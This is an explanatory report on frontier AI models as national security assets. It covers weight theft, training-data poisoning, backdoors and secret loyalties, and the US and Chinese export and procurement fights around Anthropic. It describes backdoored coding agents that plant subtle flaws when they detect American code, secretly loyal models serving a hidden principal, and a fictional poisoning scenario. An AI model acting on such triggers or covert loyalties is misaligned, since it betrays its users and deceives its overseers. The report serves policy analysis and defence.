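# Frontier AI models as national strategic assets: theft, tampering and the risks passed to systems built on them

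## What a frontier model is and where it can be stolen or altered

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise documents, answer chemistry questions and hold a conversation, whereas most earlier AI programs did only one job. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

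A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to the next layer. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, what the model has learned is stored in its weights.

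Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Copying one is cheap, because its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored as a file. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, puts the number of weights in a frontier model at hundreds of billions or trillions. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone with the file can run the model without permission, train it further, and remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Tampering with the weights, or with the data used to train them, can change what the model does for everyone who relies on it.

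### From raw data to a running service

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company has published a fair amount about how it was made. The main document is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on training and testing that a developer issues alongside a model.

Anthropic trained the model on a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models. The company's crawler, ClaudeBot, fetches the web pages, and filters then remove duplicates and sort what is left. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text for a sibling model, Claude Opus 5 (a token is a word or a piece of one). The public sources include Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face, and Anthropic added licensed collections, private datasets from third parties and the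 chats of users who allow it.

Anyone who supplies data from the sources on that list can influence the model before it is trained, and anybody can put up a web page or a code repository. At this stage an attacker can steal little beyond private datasets and the design of the filters, but can alter a lot. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants, and it needs no break-in. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with text left in public code repositories. However, outsiders cannot control whether their text survives the filters or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray".

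Pre-training uses the data to produce the base model, the first set of weights that someone could steal. It runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers rent from other companies. The developer's training engineers have access, and sometimes the computing provider's staff do too. An insider could also plant bugs in the training systems to waste time and computing power. Banerjee and Aarne find such attacks quite plausible in an arms race between the United States and China, but leave them out of their analysis.

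Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Much of this is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some of the rewards rest on human judgement, which gives still more people access to the model. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, says roughly 50,000 people had such access over eleven months. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a fairly basic attacker seeking a biological weapon. A few contractors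 also exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work, though they took no weights.

The concern in that episode was misuse of the model, and nobody has reported poisoned ratings. But a worker's preference between two answers becomes training data once the developer uses it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning at this stage mostly requires an insider, because most post-training data is private. They also argue that an insider is more likely to succeed than an outsider, because insiders can study the filters and write poisoned data that gets past them. With a contract workforce of that size, the insider may be someone the developer itself never vetted.

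Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights. Anthropic mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it uses in some tests. That version is more valuable to a thief than the commercial product because there are no safeguards to remove. An attacker could also train a poisoned copy elsewhere and replace the stored original with it.

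A deployed model combines the weights with other software, such as a chat window, tools, and filters that screen requests and answers. Fable 5.1, which is public, runs on the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricts to vetted users. The difference is that Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have the restricted model too, without the filters, which would remain on the servers.

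Most users have no access to the weights. They send and receive text through an app or an API, the interface that lets other companies' programs call the model. Cloud companies also sell access. The previous version, Fable 5, was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the Natural20 newsletter issue *Mythos 5 just got released*. Without touching the weights, an attacker could tamper with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and insert a phrase that triggers some hidden behaviour. Users' feedback also feeds into later training, so enough people pressing thumbs-up on wrong answers could skew the next version.

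### Open weights, closed weights and what others build on them

Fable 5.1 is a closed model, meaning that Anthropic sells access to it but does not publish its weights. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1. Bengio and colleagues describe levels of access in between. Some developers offer a model only inside one application, as Midjourney does with its image generator. Others give access through an API, and some of these, including OpenAI with GPT-5, let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights.

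An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one, because the developer usually withholds the training code and data. This makes a downloaded model harder to check, since its weights come without provenance, a checkable record of where the model and its data came from and what happened to them along the way.

Publishing a model's weights leaves nothing to steal and cannot be undone, but the model can still be tampered with. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded copy to behave differently and upload the result under a similar name.

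A model, open or closed, becomes an upstream model when others use it, adapt it or copy from it to make their own systems. Those products, agency tools and further models are downstream systems. A firm that fine-tunes Llama to take medical notes is downstream of Meta and inherits any flaws in Meta's weights. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which users may not switch to. A developer can also copy abilities from a stronger model without access to its weights, through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of the stronger "teacher".

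### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort threats by what an attacker damages. For a frontier model, confidentiality means keeping the weights, the training data and the developer's algorithms secret. The main threat to confidentiality is theft of the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. RAND, an American research institute, has developed a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, that rates a developer's security by how strong an attacker it can keep from the weights.

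Availability means that the model runs when people need it. An attacker might flood a data centre with traffic to knock it offline. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives protect availability well, because an outage costs the developer money straight away.

Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the weights, the data or the systems around them. Poisoning, swaps and backdoors all violate it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a context or a visual mark. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has been neglected, since nobody has written a framework for it comparable to RAND's work on theft. The small number of known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare because, as Banerjee observes in a companion essay, victims are reluctant to publicise a compromise and attackers have no reason to.

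In practice, a breach in one category can enable a breach in another. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers who break into an AI company's network, learn how its data filters work, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned data that the filters will miss. The break-in breaches confidentiality, and without it the poisoning, which breaches integrity, would probably fail.

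How easily an alteration can be detected depends on how the attacker makes it. Crude edits to a finished file, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise, cause a sudden drop in performance that is obvious when the model is compared with saved checkpoints. A swapped file may perform well, but it can be exposed by a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file that no longer matches if the file has changed. A digital signature also shows cryptographically who approved the file. Neither helps if the attacker poisoned the training data, because the developer then signs a model that is already poisoned.

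### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which is tampering that makes a model weaker, slower or less reliable, from model subversion, which makes it act for the attacker. Sabotage is easier to notice, since ordinary benchmarks would show the drop in performance. Banerjee and Aarne doubted that states would put serious resources into sabotage yet, because AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development, but they expected that to change.

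Subversion comes in degrees. The mildest is a systematic political bias, for example a model that leans towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions whatever the question. A civil service that consulted such a model every day could absorb a good deal of it. But the bias is there all the time, so evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. (Agreeing on what a neutral answer would look like is harder.)

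A backdoor is worse because it stays inactive during tests. Banerjee and Aarne give the examples of a coding model that introduces subtle vulnerabilities when it recognises a US government codebase, and a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking and then fails to engage.

The most sophisticated form of tampering is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a person's or state's interests across many situations. It needs no trigger, and the model works out when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne rate this the most severe long-term threat. They also note that the attack may be technically identical to one that installs a backdoor, with the different result coming from the model itself. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a much stronger one an aim that it conceals and pursues with judgement.

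Kwon and colleagues draw the boundary differently in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), where a model has a secret loyalty if its outputs or actions covertly advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, places such models on two scales. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from responding to a single password to constantly watching for chances to act. The second is how freely the model acts, from taking one fixed action to doing whatever it judges best for the principal. Kwon and colleagues would therefore say that a model that inserts one particular flaw when it sees one password, to benefit one state, has a narrow secret loyalty, while Banerjee and Aarne would call it a plain backdoor. Using two scales is clumsier, but it can describe mixed cases, such as a model that waits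 for a password and then chooses its own actions.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* acknowledges that it is still an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with present methods. The closest thing to a public example is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case illustrates how an undisclosed loyalty might look from outside, but it is not evidence of an attack.

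Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their day lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on anyone's behalf. Such judgements quickly go out of date. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. A secretly loyal model would need that skill, but a model can have it without being secretly loyal.

### Why a learned behaviour is harder to inspect than code

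A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with each as a separate problem. Tampered code is ordinary malware. An altered model file can run an attacker's program on any machine that loads it, and malware scanners look for such programs. A model with poisoned weights has learned to do something harmful when its input contains a certain phrase, and the weights contain no malicious program.

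In ordinary software, a malicious instruction would be a line of code that a reviewer could read, compare with last week's version and trace to whoever added it. In a neural network, the same instruction can be spread across many unlabeled weights that also do other work. Comparing versions helps little, because training shifts weights throughout the file, so legitimate and malicious updates both look like a mass of small changes. Researchers can look for statistical traces of a backdoor, and Microsoft has built a scanner that does this for open-weight models, but this means inferring the backdoor from how the model reacts rather than reading its instructions.

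Repair is difficult for the same reason. A programmer can delete a malicious line of code once it is found. A developer who finds a backdoor can train the model further to try to remove it, but this did not work with a range of safety-training methods that Anthropic tried on backdoored models. The developer can also retrain from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered, if it can establish when that was. If the poison was in the pre-training data, there may be no clean checkpoint.

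## How governments came to treat AI models as national assets

People who call frontier models national assets can mean several things. A government can designate something as critical infrastructure, which is mostly a promise to help protect it. It can restrict exports, so that foreigners need a licence to obtain the technology. It can also claim early access to a model, or some control over how the developer lets people use it. Commentators often fail to distinguish these measures, although a government can take any one of them alone. Britain, for example, designated data centres as critical infrastructure in 2024 without gaining any control over the models inside them.

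### Protection first, 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 the British government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. Operators got a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers gave health records and financial data as examples of the data to be protected. An AI model benefits from the designation only if it is hosted in a data centre.

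The following month President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum that dealt with AI models more directly. He made foreign operations against the American AI sector a top priority for US intelligence, and told agencies to share with developers what they learned about spies and hackers. He also named the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

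The US then nearly imposed export controls on the weights themselves. In January 2025, Biden's officials issued a rule that would have added a category for model weights to the list of controlled goods. Donald Trump's administration rescinded it in May, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. Two months later, in the AI Action Plan, Trump's officials proposed selling American AI to allies in packages of chips, models and software. They also wanted the government to help developers guard against hackers and insiders.

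### The order of 2 June 2026

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the government a way to get early access to AI models. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework for developers.

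The tests measure a model's cyber capabilities, roughly its skill at breaking into computer systems or defending them. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Only cyber skills count, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot tell from the published text whether its model qualifies. It has to ask, and the framework lets it do so while the model is still in development.

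A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, with critical infrastructure in mind. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The 30 days count back from the release to partners rather than the public launch, and the order sets no interval between the two.

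The early access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks, copies or tampers with the model. These conditions seem to bind the officials who handle a company's unreleased model, but Trump left the details to the agencies. He also left "access" undefined, although the risk of theft depends on what it means. The weights stay on the developer's servers if officials query the model through an API, but giving officials a copy creates another place to steal the model from.

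The scheme is voluntary, and Trump stressed that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. On paper, a developer could ignore the framework and immediately release the best hacking model in the world. But it might not dare to, because the government has other powers over AI companies, one of which Anthropic had already faced.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

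Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary), directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

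Trump and Hegseth responded in stages, on 27 February and 3 March. They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described these measures in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

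Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Lin heard the challenge under an older defence procurement law. The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The Act defines a supply chain risk, in essence, as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. The quotations are from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that dislikes the outcome of the case.

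That wording would describe model sabotage and subversion quite well, and US agencies limit Chinese models out of similar fears. But the Pentagon was complaining about restrictions that Anthropic had written openly into its contract and built into its product.

The government's lawyers said that the military and its suppliers could not work with a company that might cut off its service at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the appeal ruling that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation already under way.

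Anthropic replied that Congress wrote the 2018 Act to target hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. It also argued that the government was punishing the company for its views. But on 19 May, the day government lawyers defended the label before the D.C. Circuit, other officials were trying to work out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats.

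The courts disagreed throughout. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, while agreeing to decide quickly (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on all but one of its claims. She found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security".

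Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the verbs in the definition do not require a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its conduct did not matter. On their reading, "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation. They wrote that weighing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary of war.

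Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, looked at the Act's history in Congress, and concluded that legislators were worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits on its product becomes a supply chain risk as soon as the department finds those limits unreasonable.

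Henderson's objection is hard to answer, because almost every developer of a closed model publishes a usage policy and can cut off a customer, so nearly all of them could qualify under the majority's definition. Still, the Pentagon's underlying worry is reasonable. An armed force that builds on a closed model depends on another organisation's servers and decisions, and could lose access even if the supplier is honest. The Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying elsewhere. The February order went much further, affecting contractors whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with defence.

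On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label remains in effect for now. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of war, posted that it was still in effect after one of the court rulings against it, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

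### Eighteen days of export control

While that case was pending, the Commerce Department turned to export law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump's executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Accounts of its scope differ. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a US order to suspend the models worldwide, while Kahn (2026), in Fortune, describes a bar on foreign nationals that forced Anthropic to turn the models off. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its wording resolves most of the disagreement.

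Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included transfers to foreign persons anywhere, even Anthropic's own employees. Under the export rules, according to Harvard Law Review, organisations incorporated abroad count as foreign, as does anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so an Indian engineer with a green card did not.

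So the directive covered every foreign country, allies included, and many people inside the United States, but it did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. Late that Friday, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Presumably it could not check every user's nationality overnight. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

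Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Anthropic said publicly that officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. The two explanations are compatible. If Fable and Mythos already shared their weights in June, as the 5.1 versions do, a jailbroken Fable would have given foreign users something close to the restricted model.

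Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted such decisions made under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The legal basis was weak. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence uses in a specific group of countries but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. Letting an employee work directly with the weights probably counts as a release, while sending a customer only the model's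 text output probably does not.

Harvard Law Review argues that the Commerce Department could not convincingly treat access as equivalent to release on the grounds that a foreign laboratory can distil a model from its answers. The rules on foreigners inside the country already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies one. This is a good argument about the current regulations, but it does not show that the security worry behind Lutnick's letter was wrong.

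The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department began to relent around the same time. It authorised release to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter and puts the length of the episode at 18 days.

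Lutnick's letter was surprising after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, but it did not contradict the order. Trump's disclaimer applies only to the order's own section on frontier models, and Lutnick used export law. The distinction makes little practical difference to a developer. The letter arrived without warning, named one company, and took its two best models off the market within hours.

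### China's draft controls

China's proposal went through a more ordinary process. By July the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 concern AI, and most of the others concern solar power.

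China's draft export controls would ban some exports entirely. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) lists the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for national defence or critical information infrastructure. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, adds agents that serve core government affairs. Exporters could still apply for permission to export models with at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and models with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold, though the ministries named no models.

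With a size limit, a company can tell immediately whether its model is covered, which it cannot do with the NSA's classified threshold. But size is a crude measure, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer parameters.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through an API. The Chinese ministries want to keep the model and the knowledge of how to build it at home, but are willing to let foreigners buy its answers. The US government had taken nearly the opposite approach in Lutnick's letter in June, treating the answers as the thing to keep from foreigners. The Chinese approach is easier to enforce and better for sales, but it does nothing about distillation.

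AsiaOne also reports an exemption for technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simpler licensing for future open-source exports. This matters because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and governments cannot use export rules to recall weights that are already public.

The commerce ministry said it wanted to protect national security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also said the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The catalogue is still a draft, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the ministries published it, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

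### Sovereign models in Europe and Britain

European governments have fewer leading models to restrict, so their policy has been to pay for some of their own. These are usually called "sovereign" models, which loosely means that a country can run them without another country's permission. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, where European companies could train frontier models. France's armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company, for models that the ministry can run on French infrastructure. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to keep them secure.

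Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million to support domestic companies and research. The government also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that year, so it was counting on access to American models too.

The June letter gave advocates of sovereignty their best argument so far. Customers in London and Paris lost access to Fable 5 on the same night as everyone else because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. A home-grown model, or an open-weight one already on a domestic server, would have kept working. But this independence is only partial, because the gigafactories would still need chips, and the leading chip designer, Nvidia, is also American.

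### Secrets in a company's hands

In December 2026 it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Governments would normally classify such knowledge. Both companies told the US government before they told the public.

The public first heard of the discovery on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reproduces the passage in which the agency attributed part of the threat to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. The NSA described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement it issued with two other federal bodies the same day found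 no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and also saw no immediate threat.

In a joint statement issued on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies are bringing forward their own move to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

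Less than five months earlier, Anthropic had been much more open. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication endangered nobody, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

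The companies also defended the research in the same statement. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly because defenders have more time to act if they learn of a weakness early. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone used the June executive order, an export letter or a procurement law in this case. The companies reported their findings and decided, in consultation with officials, how much to make public. But the findings are now among the things a foreign intelligence service would most like to have, and at least one copy is on a private company's network. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Securing the models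 may matter as much as restricting access to the findings, because someone who stole the model that found the weaknesses might be able to use it to find them again.

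## Four positions on the main danger and the right response

People who agree that frontier models matter to national security disagree about the main danger. Some fear most that a rival state will steal a model. Others worry more that someone will corrupt a model that much of the economy already uses. A third group thinks that treating models as security assets is itself harmful. A fourth thinks the real weakness is relying on a supplier one does not control. These positions overlap. In July 2026, for example, Mistral signed the main open letter in favour of open weights, and its chief executive is a leading advocate of Europe building its own models.

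### Theft, and security on a state's scale

A state that steals a finished model avoids the research, the training run and the difficulty of getting chips despite American export controls. Delaney and co-authors, in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), argue that the most valuable target is a model its developer has not yet released, because stealing it would let a state catch up with the developer, whereas waiting for the public version would leave it months behind. If the stolen model can also do AI research, the gain compounds, and Delaney and co-authors think China could then pull ahead because it has better energy infrastructure and is willing to build on a huge scale. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds the commercial worry that Chinese companies could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones and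 undercut the American company that made the original.

Advocates of this position then argue that companies will not buy enough protection on their own. Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND report that introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. For example, if a foreign state plants backdoors to use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors do not will fall behind them. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind was at the time planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 keeps out opportunistic professionals, but not crime syndicates or insiders.

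According to Delaney and co-authors, a further problem is that AI companies have a reason to wait for one another to fix the open-source software libraries they all use, because a company that pays to fix one also protects its competitors.

A company probably could not stop a hostile intelligence service alone, even if it wanted to. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold compares AI laboratories to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs". He was replying to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had proposed legally requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports transparency and has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, but disclosure does not stop spies. The protection also cannot be added at the last minute, because secure data centres take years to build and models improve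 within months.

This camp therefore thinks the government should help, and should start before it is sure that it needs to. Its members disagree about how much the government should do. Nevo wants "optionality", meaning that the government would spend two to three years leading work on the hardware, software, staffing and buildings that SL5 requires. These could then be deployed quickly if a model turned out to be strategically vital. Until then companies could carry on as before, which makes the proposal easier to accept.

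Arnold would compel them. He would leave low-risk models almost alone, and require developers of mid-risk models to run safety evaluations and keep the weights secret. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that makes the models and the methods for building them state secrets. Delaney and co-authors fall in between. They would require companies to tell the government about their internal models, and officials would share intelligence about attackers in return.

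All of these writers take tampering into account. Nevo lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft, and Delaney and co-authors observe that a saboteur gets into a laboratory the same way a thief does. On that view, good security against intruders protects against both. But the argument does not cover an attacker who corrupts a model from outside by planting text in public data.

### Tampering with a model that everyone uses

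After a theft, the original model still works as before, and the harm depends on what the thief does with the copy. A corrupted model harms the people who rely on it until somebody notices. This is the main reason to rank tampering above theft, and it gets stronger as more organisations use the same few models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. They suggest that if North Korea learned that American agencies were using AI agents to speed up paperwork, it would have a strong incentive to backdoor those agents.

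Their main illustration is a story set in late 2028. By then AI coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, produce about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent billions breaking into software one system at a time, and defenders keep closing the holes. But a handful of these agents write most of the code, so subverting one would reach all its users at once.

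The officers use deceptive emails to staff to gain access to a leading AI company. There they learn enough about its data filters to slip poisoned code into the training of its next coding agent. The finished agent mostly writes sound code, but when it detects signs that it is working on American software, it sometimes adds a subtle flaw, such as a mistake in how a program checks passwords in an unusual case. It does this rarely enough that the number of flaws stays within the normal range for AI-written code.

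Within weeks of the agent's release, millions of engineers are using it, including some at banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Chinese intelligence uses the flaws in a coordinated attack and gains full control of financial, military and industrial systems. Researchers at the AI company discover the corruption only nine months after the release. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so companies and agencies have to rewrite years' worth of infrastructure, and some of the companies' customers switch to Chinese software companies.

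The story is fiction, and the attack works only if the poisoned data survives filtering, the trigger doesn't fire during the developer's own tests, and human reviewers miss the pattern for months. The plot also starts with a break-in, so Nevo's controls might have stopped it. But however the poisoned data got in, a company that discovers its coding agent was subverted has to suspect everything the agent wrote. That makes the damage harder to assess than after a theft, when the company knows roughly what it has lost.

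Some attackers could also get round a secure perimeter because they run it, and Banerjee and Aarne single out executives. A chief executive can override security rules, justify unusual access as a business need and influence an internal review. Such a person might be tempted to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty, and would not need to steal the weights to do it. Ordinary criminals, by contrast, have little reason to tamper with models, because ransomware and theft pay better.

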